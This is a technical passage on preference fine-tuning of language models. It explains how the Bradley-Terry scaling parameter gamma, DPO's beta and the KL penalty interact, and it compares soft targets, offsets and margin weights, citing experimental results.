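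Research on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from comparisons of short stretches of behaviour, keeps the two apart. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for such methods, replaces human annotators with simulated teachers that know the true reward. The simulated teacher draws its preference from the Bradley-Terry model, with a "rationality constant" in the place of gamma, and a separate step then flips the result with probability ε. If both are at work, the probability that the label favours the better option is

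P = ε + (1 − 2ε) × sigmoid(gamma × m).

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for annotators who answer at random 10% of the time has exactly this form, with ε at 0.05. The table compares three judges, with margins in rating points:

| Judge | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 9 | Limit at very large margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma 0.3, no errors | 57% | 71% | 94% | 100% |
| Infinite gamma, 10% errors | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
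| Gamma 1.1, 10% errors | 70% | 87% | 90% | 90% |

*RIME* (2024) proposes a method for learning from noisy preferences and tests it on labels from the judge in the middle row, which it calls the "Mistake" teacher. This teacher always identifies the better option, then flips the label at a fixed rate. Another teacher, "Equal", returns a tie whenever the difference in reward is below a threshold, so its preferences jump from one half to certainty instead of rising along a sigmoid.

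These distinctions affect learning. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a review that describes simulated teachers of the same design, reports that two of the algorithms tested with them did well only when the teacher made no errors, and got much worse as its preferences became more random.

Distinguishing noise from errors requires data at more than one margin. If people choose the higher-rated response in 90% of pairs that are one point apart, a gamma of 2.2 with no errors and an infinite gamma with a 10% error rate fit equally well. At a margin of 3, the first predicts 99.9% and the second still predicts 90%.

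Using gamma to absorb errors of this kind can make the targets for close pairs too low. Suppose people accidentally pick the lower-rated response in 10% of pairs that are nine points apart. A developer who sets gamma to match those pairs gets 2.2/9, or 0.24, which gives a target of only 56% at a margin of 1. Yet the same people may be quite reliable on close pairs apart from the accidents. MMPO's formula has no term for errors, so a developer who wants to account for them separately from gamma would have to add ε, as in the equation above.

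### Where the name "rationality coefficient" comes from

Kim and colleagues note that researchers commonly call gamma the rationality coefficient. The name comes from reward learning, a field that tries to infer what people want from what they do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of human behaviour towards a robot as choices from a set of options. When a person compares two movements of the robot, the options are the two movements. When a person switches the robot off, the options are switching it off and leaving it alone. In each case the probability of an option is proportional to

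exp(coefficient × reward of the option),

where, in their words, the coefficient "models how rational the human is". Researchers call this a Boltzmann choice, after the physicist whose formula for the energies of particles has the same shape. With only two options it reduces to Bradley-Terry, and the coefficient is gamma. At infinity the person always picks the best option, so a choice becomes a strict constraint: the true reward must rank the chosen option at least as high as all the others.

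These papers write the coefficient as beta, which is easy to confuse with DPO's beta, a different quantity. *B-Pref* also uses gamma, but for the rate at which a simulated teacher discounts the earlier parts of a clip.

Jeon and colleagues also derive the formula without Gumbel noise. They consider a person who settles for good enough options, whose choices fall short of the best by some average amount but are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. This again gives the Boltzmann choice, with a smaller coefficient for a larger average shortfall. In the running example, a judge with a gamma of 0.5 picks B over A 27% of the time and loses 2 points when she does, so her average shortfall is 0.54 points.

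Calling gamma a "rationality" coefficient is slightly misleading. If seven annotators in ten prefer A because it is short and three prefer B because it is thorough, nobody has made a mistake, but fitting this split still requires a low coefficient. In preference data, gamma reflects lapses of attention, differences of taste and inconsistent ratings.

The coefficient also depends on the task as much as on the person. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate coefficient for each type of behaviour when they combine several. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which applies their framework to six types of feedback, lists ratings and comparisons as separate types. This distinction matters for MMPO because it converts ratings into comparison probabilities. The noise in GPT-4's ratings, in Reddit votes and in direct choices between two answers could all differ, but MMPO uses a single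 gamma per dataset for whatever combination of these is present.

### Overestimating and underestimating rationality

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when the assumed coefficient is wrong. Earlier work usually either left the coefficient out, which is the same as setting it to 1, or fixed it at a convenient value. The main experiments used small gridworlds in which a simulated person gives a robot demonstrations, compares two routes or stops the robot partway. The robot infers the person's reward function from five pieces of feedback, and its score is the reward it loses by acting on the inferred function instead of the true one.

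Ghosal and colleagues compared three settings of the coefficient: the default of 1, the true value, and an estimate. For the estimate, the simulated person first gave feedback on four known reward functions, five times each, and the researchers chose the coefficient that made this feedback most probable. When the feedback was very noisy, the estimate did much better than the default and about as well as the true value. Overestimating the coefficient damaged the inference badly, much more than underestimating it did, so the researchers advise erring on the low side.

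Suppose that A's true reward is one point higher than B's, but the annotator picks B. Under the true rewards, the model gives that choice a probability of 25% with the coefficient at 1.1, 10% at 2.2 and 1.2% at 4.4. At 4.4, this one mistake counts as evidence of 81 to 1 for the reverse ranking with the same margin. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises.

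Their argument that a low coefficient is safe has a weaker basis. They state that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any coefficient. But the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula, which also depends on the reward function. Suppose one candidate reward function puts option A ahead by one point and another puts it ahead by two. At every positive, finite coefficient, the choice of A is more probable under the second candidate, even if the first is true. At a coefficient of 0, all candidates are equally likely and the feedback carries no information. The simulations support a moderate underestimate, but an extreme one clearly makes the feedback less informative.

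People don't always err in the way the Boltzmann formula describes, and Ghosal and colleagues simulated some of the alternatives. Estimating the coefficient helped when the simulated person was short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moments of a route, but not when the person was unduly optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, it often fell well short of a perfect model of the bias.

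They also ran a study with seven people, using controls that deliberately made demonstrations hard. Estimating the coefficient improved what the robot learned from the demonstrations. It made little difference for comparisons, because the participants chose almost perfectly. So the human evidence for estimating the coefficient comes from demonstrations, while preference fine-tuning uses comparisons, often between long answers that are much harder to judge than routes on a grid.

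The coefficient's value mattered in these experiments because the robot chose among a fixed set of 1,000 candidate reward functions. A reward model that learns only from hard labels can compensate for a wrong coefficient by rescaling its rewards, for example halving them all if the coefficient is doubled. MMPO also rules out this compensation, because the ratings fix the margins and changing gamma therefore changes the targets. If gamma is too high, a pair that GPT-4 rated in the wrong order gets a target that strongly favors the worse response. Ghosal and colleagues found the same kind of overconfidence, though gridworld experiments can't establish how much it would harm a language model.

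## How the scaling parameter relates to DPO's beta and the KL penalty

Gamma sets the target probability for a pair of responses. A developer also has to choose how far the language model should move to match that target, using the coefficient beta in DPO or the KL coefficient lambda in reinforcement learning on a reward model. If training reached its exact optimum, doubling gamma would have the same effect as halving beta or lambda. Real training runs stop earlier, so the separate values matter as well as their ratio.

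### Three numbers called "temperature"

Papers use the word "temperature" and the letter beta for several of these numbers. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the KL coefficient a temperature parameter and writes it as beta. Kim and colleagues use beta for both the KL coefficient and the DPO coefficient, as the original DPO paper does. *A-IPO* (Wang, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which presents a variant of DPO that infers the user's intention, uses one beta both as the KL coefficient and in gamma's position, multiplying the reward inside the Bradley-Terry formula. Taken literally, its equations for the reward and the preference probability would together put beta squared in front of Delta, but its training loss has only one beta.

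This table keeps the three numbers apart:

| Number | Where it enters | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma | Target: p = sigmoid(gamma × m) | Targets move closer to 1 |
| Beta | Predicted reward gap: u = beta × Delta | A smaller Delta is enough to match a given target |
| Lambda | Objective: average reward − lambda × KL | The optimal model stays closer to its reference |

A higher noise scale s means more randomness, as a higher temperature does in physics. Gamma is 1/s, so it acts as an inverse temperature.

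*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) uses separate symbols for two coefficients in its variant of DPO. One converts log-ratios into reward units, and the other multiplies the recorded strength of the preference. The loss subtracts this second product from the reward gap inside the sigmoid, so the second coefficient sets an offset, not a soft target.

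### The log-ratio gap that matches a target

MMPO's loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted reward gap equals gamma × m. In DPO that gap is beta × Delta, so the best fit is

beta × Delta = gamma × m, or Delta = gamma × m / beta.

For example, a gamma of 1.1 and a margin of 2 points give a target of 90%. The required Delta is 22 at a beta of 0.1 and 220 at a beta of 0.01. The model predicts 90% in both cases, but it has to change far more in the second. If both responses are 200 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and training raises the winner's log-probability as much as it lowers the loser's, a Delta of 22 raises the probability of each token in the winner by about 6% on average. A Delta of 220 raises it by about 73%.

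The same equation gives the whole optimal model if every response y to a prompt has a rating q(y) and the model matches the target for every pair. The margin of a pair is the difference between two ratings, so log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − gamma × q(y) / beta must have the same value for all responses to the prompt. Solving for π gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(gamma × q(y) / beta) / Z(x),

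where Z(x) again makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO, with gamma × q as the reward.

Each extra rating point therefore multiplies a response's probability, relative to the reference model, by exp(gamma / beta). With gamma at 1.1, the assumed judge prefers the response rated one point higher, with odds of 3 to 1. At a beta of 1, training would multiply the model's odds by the same factor of 3. At a beta of 0.5 the factor is 9, and at 0.1 it is about 60,000. So even a gamma that describes a fairly noisy judge can change the language model greatly if beta is small.

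### A reward model followed by a KL penalty

The other route trains a reward model on the soft targets and then uses reinforcement learning. If the reward model matches every target, its reward for a response is gamma × q(y) plus a constant that can differ between prompts. Putting this reward into the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective gives

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(gamma × q(y) / lambda) / Z(x).

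The constant cancels, as it did in the derivation of DPO. Gamma doesn't appear in the reinforcement-learning objective, but it affects the result through the size of the rewards. Doubling gamma doubles every reward gap, and doubling lambda offsets this exactly. For example, a gamma of 1.1 with a lambda of 0.1 has the same optimum as a gamma of 2.2 with a lambda of 0.2.

The cancellation works because gamma stretches all reward gaps by the same factor. *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) proposes giving each pair its own scaling factor while the reward model is learning, which makes the relation between reward gaps and log-odds non-linear. Reinforcement learning then uses only the rewards, but their gaps already reflect the different factors, so no single change to lambda could undo the effect.

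### When only the ratio matters

The two optimal models depend only on gamma / beta and gamma / lambda if several conditions hold. The reference model must give every response a positive probability, as Khorasani and colleagues assume, because the formula multiplies that probability and can't raise it from zero. The network must be able to represent the optimal model, and training must find it. The targets must also be below 1, because a hard label of 1 would require an infinite gap.

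The data must also connect the responses. A dataset with one pair per prompt determines Delta only for those two responses. Delta for any other pair depends on how the model generalizes, which may differ between DPO and a separate reward model. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the rewards implied by DPO generalize worse to unfamiliar data.

Matching the target doesn't guarantee that the trained model gives the winner the higher probability. The winner's final log-probability minus the loser's is

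reference gap + gamma × m / beta,

where the reference gap is the same difference under the reference model. It can be very negative, for instance because the winner is much longer. Suppose it is −30. With gamma at 1.1, a margin of 2 and beta at 0.1, the final gap is −30 + 22 = −8, so the trained model still makes the loser about 3,000 times as probable as the winner. At a beta of 0.01 the final gap is +190.

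With the soft target above and lambda equal to beta, DPO and reinforcement learning both lead to a final gap of −8. They can therefore have the same objective even when the optimal model doesn't prefer the labelled winner in every pair, contrary to what Yang and colleagues conclude from cases like this. With hard labels the two differ, because DPO's loss keeps falling as Delta grows, while reinforcement learning on a finite reward still has a finite optimum.

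### Why beta alone cannot reveal the annotators' noise

Ordinary DPO has no gamma, but its beta includes an assumption about noise. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, derives this by leaving the noise scale s in the Bradley-Terry formula, where the usual derivation sets it to 1. If rewards are in rating points and lambda is in points per unit of KL, the optimal model satisfies m = lambda × Delta. The probability that the winner wins is then

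sigmoid(m / s) = sigmoid((lambda / s) × Delta),

so beta = lambda / s.

A lambda of 0.1 with a noise scale of 1 gives the same beta as a lambda of 0.2 with a noise scale of 2. The loss is identical for every pair, so preference labels can't distinguish the two cases. If a beta of 0.1 works better than 0.05, the reason could be more decisive annotators or a need for a stronger penalty. Khorasani and colleagues likewise note that, in reward models, multiplying all the rewards and the noise scale by the same number leaves every preference probability unchanged.

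MMPO's ratings give the rewards a unit. Since gamma is 1/s, the formula becomes beta = lambda × gamma, so lambda, the penalty in rating points, is beta / gamma. Training with a gamma of 1.1 and a beta of 0.1 therefore has the same optimum as maximising the average rating minus 0.09 points per unit of KL. In the reward-model route above, the rewards already included gamma, so that lambda corresponds directly to beta. This interpretation depends on choosing the right gamma, which the ratings alone don't provide.

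Known margins can sometimes determine a noise scale. Khorasani and colleagues analyse a model in which each comparison has a score equal to (reward gap − margin) / scale. They prove that the scores determine the scale only if the margins can't all be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. For example, if A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, and A beats C by 3, no three numbers have those differences, so the scores determine the scale. The scores can't determine the scale if the margins are calculated from one rating per response, as in MMPO, or if there is only one pair, as for most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data.

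### Why beta affects how far training gets

Training changes a model in small steps that depend on the slope of the loss. The slope of DPO's loss with respect to Delta is

−beta × sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to Delta has size beta / 2 at the start, when Delta is 0. With a smaller beta, Delta has to move further from 0 to reach a given predicted probability, and each step is also smaller. With a soft target p, the slope is beta × (sigmoid(beta × Delta) − p), which has the same factor of beta in front.

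This is why settings with the same ratio of gamma to beta can produce different models. For a margin of 2, a gamma of 1.1 with a beta of 0.1 and a gamma of 0.11 with a beta of 0.01 both have their optimum at a Delta of 22. The initial slope is 0.040 in the first case and 0.00055 in the second, about 73 times smaller. Under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is the learning rate times the slope, Delta would have barely changed in the second run by the time it had moved much of the way to 22 in the first.

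Kruzhilov measured the effect of beta in standard DPO with hard labels by training Qwen3-4B on 36,299 human preference pairs from HelpSteer3. All runs used SGD with the same learning-rate setting. The average gradient size at the first logged step was proportional to beta to within about 2% over a twentyfold range. The table shows how far the model had moved, measured on held-out prompts and pairs at each run's best epoch. Its last row gives beta times the mean Delta.

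| Beta | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL per token | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Mean Delta | 16 | 28 | 122 | 152 | 75 | 22 | 12 |
| Beta × mean Delta | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

KL peaks near a beta of 0.0025, whereas it would fall steadily as beta increases if beta only controlled how closely the model stays to its reference. When beta is very small, the slope of the loss is too weak to move the model far in the available steps. When beta is large, the model moves quickly at first, but the slope fades because even a modest Delta makes beta × Delta large.

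Kruzhilov describes this with a simple stopping rule: training effectively ends once the slope falls below some tolerance t. Solving for Delta gives

Delta at stopping = ln(beta / t − 1) / beta.

If beta is at most 2t, the slope is below the tolerance from the start and the model stays close to its reference. Delta is largest at a beta of about 4.6t. The peak in the HelpSteer3 runs implies a t of about 0.0006, and fitting the whole curve of mean Delta gives almost the same value. The two estimates aren't independent because they come from the same runs. The rule predicts only the shape of the curve, not its height. At a beta of 0.0025, it gives a Delta of about 430 for a single pair, while the measured average was 152.

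The same rule suggests that soft targets need a larger beta to get training started. The initial slope is beta × (p − 1/2), where p is the target probability. To exceed the tolerance t, beta must be above 10t for a 60% target, compared with 2t for a hard label. Kruzhilov didn't test this.

### Equal losses from different models

DPO's loss depends on beta and Delta only through their product. A Delta of 100 at a beta of 0.01 and a Delta of 50 at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first model has moved twice as far, as measured by Delta. As beta approaches 0, the loss approaches 0.69, its value at the start of training, however well the model separates winners from losers. Loss values from runs with different betas are therefore not comparable.

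Kruzhilov demonstrated this with two settings on UltraFeedback. One used a beta of 0.01 and the other a beta of 0.02 with half the learning rate, so that beta times the learning rate was the same. These are averages over four repetitions of each, with the losses and KL taken after six passes through the data:

| | Beta 0.01 | Beta 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.5210 | 0.5219 |
| KL per token | 0.81 | 0.28 |
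| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 48.6% | 62.4% |

In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and the win rates here use the benchmark's correction for answer length. The losses differ by less than 0.001, while KL differs by a factor of about 3 and the win rate by about 14 points. Choosing the model by its loss would have selected the one with the lower win rate. The judge was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the exact win rates depend on that judge, but the same setting also scored about 2 points higher on IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check.

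The effect varied in other experiments. Two runs with Ministral-3B, another small model, ended with similar losses but a sixfold difference in KL. On HelpSteer3 the difference was about tenfold, but this came from one repetition. One of the two KL values was also so small that sampling error made an early estimate negative, which a true KL can't be. On HH-RLHF, a noisier preference dataset, the validation losses differed by up to 0.03 during training, so matching the product of beta and the learning rate doesn't always make the loss curves coincide.

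MMPO's loss has the same problem because it also depends on the product of beta and Delta. Validation accuracy avoids the problem because it depends only on whether Delta is positive.

### Dividing the loss by beta

Kruzhilov's remedy is to divide DPO's loss by beta and subtract a constant, so that it is zero at the start of training:

normalised loss = (1 / beta) × ln((1 + exp(−beta × Delta)) / 2).

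Dividing by a positive number and subtracting a constant don't change which model has the lowest loss. The slope becomes −sigmoid(−beta × Delta), which is −1/2 at the start for every beta. Beta still determines how quickly the slope approaches 0 as Delta grows, but a small beta no longer shrinks the first steps. Under the stopping rule, a smaller beta now always leads to a larger Delta. As beta approaches 0, the loss approaches −Delta / 2, which has no minimum. In Kruzhilov's experiments, training was less stable with a beta of 0 than with any positive beta.

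The normalised loss also distinguishes runs that previously looked identical. In a shorter, single repetition of the UltraFeedback comparison, the final training loss was −17.5 at a beta of 0.01 and −9.0 at 0.02.

Under SGD, switching to the normalised loss is equivalent to dividing the learning rate by beta, so it shouldn't produce a better model than standard DPO with a suitable learning rate. Kruzhilov tested this on HelpSteer3 with eight pairs of runs and adjusted learning rates. The win rates were 54.7% for standard DPO and 55.5% for the normalised version, and the difference was not statistically significant.

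A developer could divide MMPO's loss by beta in the same way, but this would only partly equalise settings with the same ratio. In the earlier example, the initial slopes would become 0.40 for the 90% target and 0.055 for the 55% target. The difference between them would shrink from 73-fold to about sevenfold, and the remaining difference comes from the targets.

### How much carries over to ordinary training

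Kruzhilov's paper is a single-author preprint, and all its experiments used hard labels, models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters, and LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small set of added parameters. For Qwen3-4B, LoRA trained 33 million parameters, under 1% of the model. The formulas for the slope and the loss don't depend on model size, but the peak could be in quite a different place if the model were larger or all its parameters were trained.

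The choice of optimizer matters more. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been. Multiplying every gradient by beta scales the numerator and denominator equally, so beta cancels. This fails only when the gradients are so small that a constant added to the denominator, 10^−8 by default, becomes significant. Kruzhilov estimates that at the start of training, this constant halves the steps when beta is about 0.0000007 for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback, and about 0.00001 for a different model on HH-RLHF. Common values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.2, are about a thousand times larger or more. In runs with AdamW on UltraFeedback, models trained with a beta of 0.000001 or less stayed near the reference model, while those trained with a beta of 0.001 clearly learned.

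The peak near 0.0025 is therefore a poor guide to choosing beta with AdamW. But gamma and beta aren't interchangeable even when beta no longer affects the step size, because a smaller beta still requires a larger Delta to match the same target, and training has a limited number of steps to reach it.

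## How soft targets change the training signal

MMPO's loss on a pair is lowest when the predicted reward gap u equals gamma × m. Gamma also affects how training reaches that point, because each step follows the slope of the loss, which depends on gamma. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as u grows, as do the losses of other methods that use the same margin as an offset or a loss weight.

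### The slope of the soft-target loss

The soft-target loss gives −log sigmoid(u) a weight of p and −log sigmoid(−u) a weight of 1 − p. The derivatives of these two terms are sigmoid(u) − 1 and sigmoid(u), so

slope = p × (sigmoid(u) − 1) + (1 − p) × sigmoid(u) = sigmoid(u) − p.

Training follows the negative gradient of the loss. With respect to the gap u, this is p − sigmoid(u), the target probability minus the predicted one. When it is positive, training increases the gap. In DPO, u is beta × Delta, so the negative gradient with respect to Delta has an extra factor of beta.

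A hard label has p = 1, and its push, 1 − sigmoid(u), is positive at every finite gap. With p = sigmoid(gamma × m), the push is zero at u = gamma × m and negative beyond it. For a margin of 1 and a gamma of 1.1, the target is 75% and the pushes are:

| Predicted gap u | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Soft target | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.20 |

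The soft target's push is lower by 0.25 at every gap, which is 1 − p. This follows from the identity −log sigmoid(−u) = −log sigmoid(u) + u, which turns the loss into

loss = −log sigmoid(u) + (1 − p) × u.

A soft target p adds a penalty to the ordinary hard-label loss of 1 − p for each unit of the model's score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. At a margin of 3, the penalty is 0.04 per unit, so the pair trains almost like a hard-labelled one until its gap gets large.

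Soft targets also limit the harm from a wrong label, mainly because they stop pushing the model toward the wrong response at a finite gap. A 75% target stops once the gap reaches 1.1 in favour of the wrong response, whereas a hard label never stops. The soft target also reduces the push modestly when the model strongly (and correctly) prefers the labelled loser. In that case the push approaches 0.75, compared with 1 for a hard label.

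Training on other pairs can raise the model's prediction for a pair above its target, and the pair's own gradient then brings it back down. If the model can't tell two pairs apart, and their targets are 60% and 90%, their gradients cancel when it predicts 75% for both.

### Which pairs count most at the start

At the start of DPO training, when u = 0 on every pair, the push is

p − 1/2 = (1/2) × tanh(gamma × m / 2),

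where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. A hard label gives every pair a push of 0.5 at this point. With soft targets, the push depends on the margin, and gamma sets how strongly:

| Gamma | Margin of 1 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 9 | Ratio of margin 9 to margin 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 | 0.022 | 9.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 5.9 |
| 1.1 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
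| 4.4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

With gamma at 0.3, a pair rated nine points apart counts about six times as much in the first training steps as a pair rated one point apart. With gamma at 4.4, the two count equally. Gamma therefore affects how much the model learns early on from closely rated pairs, which are the most likely to be ranked in the wrong order.

A lower gamma also scales down the gradients from all pairs together. Under SGD, this slows training as a lower learning rate would. Adam mostly cancels this shrinkage, as it cancels the factor of beta.

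The weighting changes during training. At a gamma of 1.1, pairs whose scores differ by one point reach their target at a gap of 1.1, but the loss keeps widening the gap for three-point pairs until it reaches 3.3. Once close pairs reach their target, they mainly limit further widening, because their gradient reverses when their gap exceeds the target.

### Very large and very small values of gamma

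As gamma grows, the push on every pair with a nonzero margin approaches that of a hard label. In practice, soft and hard labels become hard to distinguish well before the limit, because the stopping point moves beyond the gaps that training reaches. In Kruzhilov's main series of hard-label runs, the average gap at the best epoch was 3.7 or less for every beta. With a gamma of 4.4, even a pair with a one-point margin has a stopping point of 4.4, so this gamma would have held back only pairs with above-average gaps.

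Ties are the exception because their push is 1/2 − sigmoid(u) at every finite gamma, which pulls the gap towards zero. A developer using hard labels has to drop a tie or pick a winner, and an arbitrary winner gets the same initial push of 0.5 as a clear one.

Training a model to have no preference between tied responses makes sense only if equal ratings mean equal quality. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), human annotators rated each response in a pair on a five-point scale and then compared the two directly. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A target computed from those ratings would train the model to have no preference in these cases.

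At the other end, tanh(z) is close to z when z is small, so the initial push is about gamma × m / 4. It is proportional to the margin, which explains the ratio of 9 in the table's first row. The loss near u = 0 is then approximately

loss ≈ constant + (u − gamma × m)² / 8.

This is least-squares regression with gamma × m as the value to predict. It resembles IPO's squared loss, except that IPO sets the same target gap for every pair. A developer can compensate for a tiny gamma by lowering beta, but training under SGD then becomes very slow.

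### Four other losses on the same pair

Suppose again that m = 1 and gamma = 1.1, so that the target is 75%. An offset method subtracts a required amount, here 1.1, from the predicted gap. A weighting method multiplies the ordinary loss by the margin. Geometric averaging multiplies the gap inside the sigmoid by 2p − 1, which is 0.5 here. The table gives each method's loss and its push at three gaps:

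| Method | Loss | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 1.1 | Push at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | −log sigmoid(u) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Soft target | −p log sigmoid(u) − (1 − p) log sigmoid(−u) | 0.25 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Offset of 1.1 | −log sigmoid(u − 1.1) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Weight of m | −m × log sigmoid(u) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Geometric averaging | −log sigmoid((2p − 1) × u) | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

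Only the soft target stops pushing the gap wider at a finite size. The other methods push it wider however large it already is, except that geometric averaging and weighting ignore pairs with a zero margin. Conflicting labels, regularisation or the end of training can still keep the gap finite under these other methods.

The name "required offset" is slightly misleading, because a gap of 1.1 is not a threshold. The offset shifts the whole curve to the right, so the push at 1.1 is 0.5, the same as an ordinary hard label has at a gap of zero.

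This shift makes the model overconfident when annotators disagree. Suppose 75% of annotators choose A over B and each label carries an offset of 1.1 in favour of its winner. The opposing pushes cancel at a gap of 1.87, where the model predicts 87% for A. With ordinary hard labels in the same proportions, the model would predict the correct 75%.

### Offsets in reward models and in DPO

Touvron and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, tested offsets in a reward model for helpfulness. One version of the loss used offsets of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four levels of preference strength, and another used 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model scored the preferred response higher:

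| Offsets | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The average gain was at most half a point. The large offsets helped most on clear pairs and slightly hurt the closest ones. This is consistent with the slope of the loss, whose magnitude starts at 0.95 for a clear pair with an offset of 3 and at 0.5 for a pair with no offset.

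Touvron and colleagues also found that the offsets pushed the rewards towards two separate clusters, and that larger offsets made the split stronger. They warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to this change in the reward distribution. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 text with the same title as the statistical review cited earlier, the Llama 3 team removed the offset because its benefit diminished after scaling. The 2025 text also says that most developers still use only the direction of a preference, not its strength.

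Amini and colleagues brought the offset to DPO. If g is the winner's score minus the loser's, their loss is

loss = −log sigmoid(beta × Delta − alpha × ln g),

where alpha sets the strength of the offset and was 1 in their main experiments. The logarithm has an important effect here, because ln g is negative when g is below 1. In that case the method demands less than ordinary DPO. With alpha at 1, the push at the start is g / (1 + g), which is 0.09 for a score difference of 0.1, 0.5 for a difference of 1, and 0.67 for a difference of 2. Near-ties therefore get almost no initial push, much as they do with soft targets.

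In their first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, using scores from a sentiment classifier. The scores of two reviews with the same sentiment could differ by at most 0.5, so their offset was always negative and their initial push was at most a third. The scores of reviews with opposite sentiments differed by between 1 and 2, which gave an initial push of between a half and two thirds. Much of the method's effect must have come from giving less weight to pairs with the same sentiment.

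"Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset" compares its method with ordinary DPO by training models with 14 values of beta, sampling twice from each, and measuring the reward and the KL divergence from the original model. A result is on the Pareto front if no other result has both a higher reward and a lower KL. The offset method produced all of the points on the front with 5,000 and 10,000 training pairs, and 66% with 7,500. In a similar experiment on reducing toxic text with GPT-Neo 2.7B, it produced all of the points with 8,000 and 9,000 pairs, and 57% with 10,000. On the two smaller toxicity datasets, ordinary DPO barely reduced toxicity, while the offset method cut it by almost half.

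The evidence is weaker on a summarization task that is closer to ordinary preference fine-tuning, in which people rated summaries on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared summaries from the two methods at five sampling temperatures, and the offset method won 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of the time. Each percentage comes from 100 test prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points, so only the 62% is clearly above one half.

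Amini and colleagues also tried using the score difference, rather than its logarithm, as the offset in the film-review task. This still did better than ordinary DPO, but it reached a reward of 0.8 only at a KL of about 1, compared with 0.4 for the logarithm. Unlike the logarithm, the difference is always positive, so it strengthens the training signal on every pair, including near-ties. When they varied alpha between 0 and 1, the highest rewards came at 1 and the lowest KL at smaller values, so alpha has to be tuned much as gamma does.

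### Margins as loss weights

Wang and colleagues put the strength of the preference outside the logarithm:

loss = −m × log sigmoid(u).

The scaled Bradley-Terry loss multiplies each pair's loss by m, which is 1, 2 or 3 for "slightly better", "better" and "much better". The label comes from a direct comparison of the two responses instead of two separate ratings. A "much better" pair therefore counts as three copies of a "slightly better" one. At u = 0, the gradient with respect to u has magnitude 0.5, 1 or 1.5. Soft targets with a very small gamma give gradients in the same 1 : 2 : 3 proportions at the start, but each gradient falls to zero at a finite gap.

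The weights affect what the model's probabilities mean when labels conflict. Suppose seven annotators find A slightly better than B, each with a weight of 1, and three find B much better, each with a weight of 3. The total weight is 7 for A and 9 for B, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts 44% for A, although 70% of the annotators chose it. The prediction is now A's share of the total preference strength instead of its share of the votes. This is a drawback when the goal is to please the most annotators, but it might be preferable for avoiding serious failures.

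In their own data, Wang and colleagues combined the annotators' judgments before training. For each pair they took the three most similar judgments and averaged them, then dropped pairs with wide disagreement or an average that rounded to zero. This left 6,766 training pairs. They trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with the ordinary loss, with offsets of 1 to 3, and with weights of 1 to 3. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 response pairs, and also tried the DPO version of each loss:

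| | Ordinary loss | Offset | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, trained directly | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| RewardBench, after training on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| DPO: MT-Bench | 8.66 | 8.58 | 8.74 |
| DPO: AlpacaEval 2 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 41.0 |
| DPO: Arena Hard | 52.8 | 52.6 | 52.9 |

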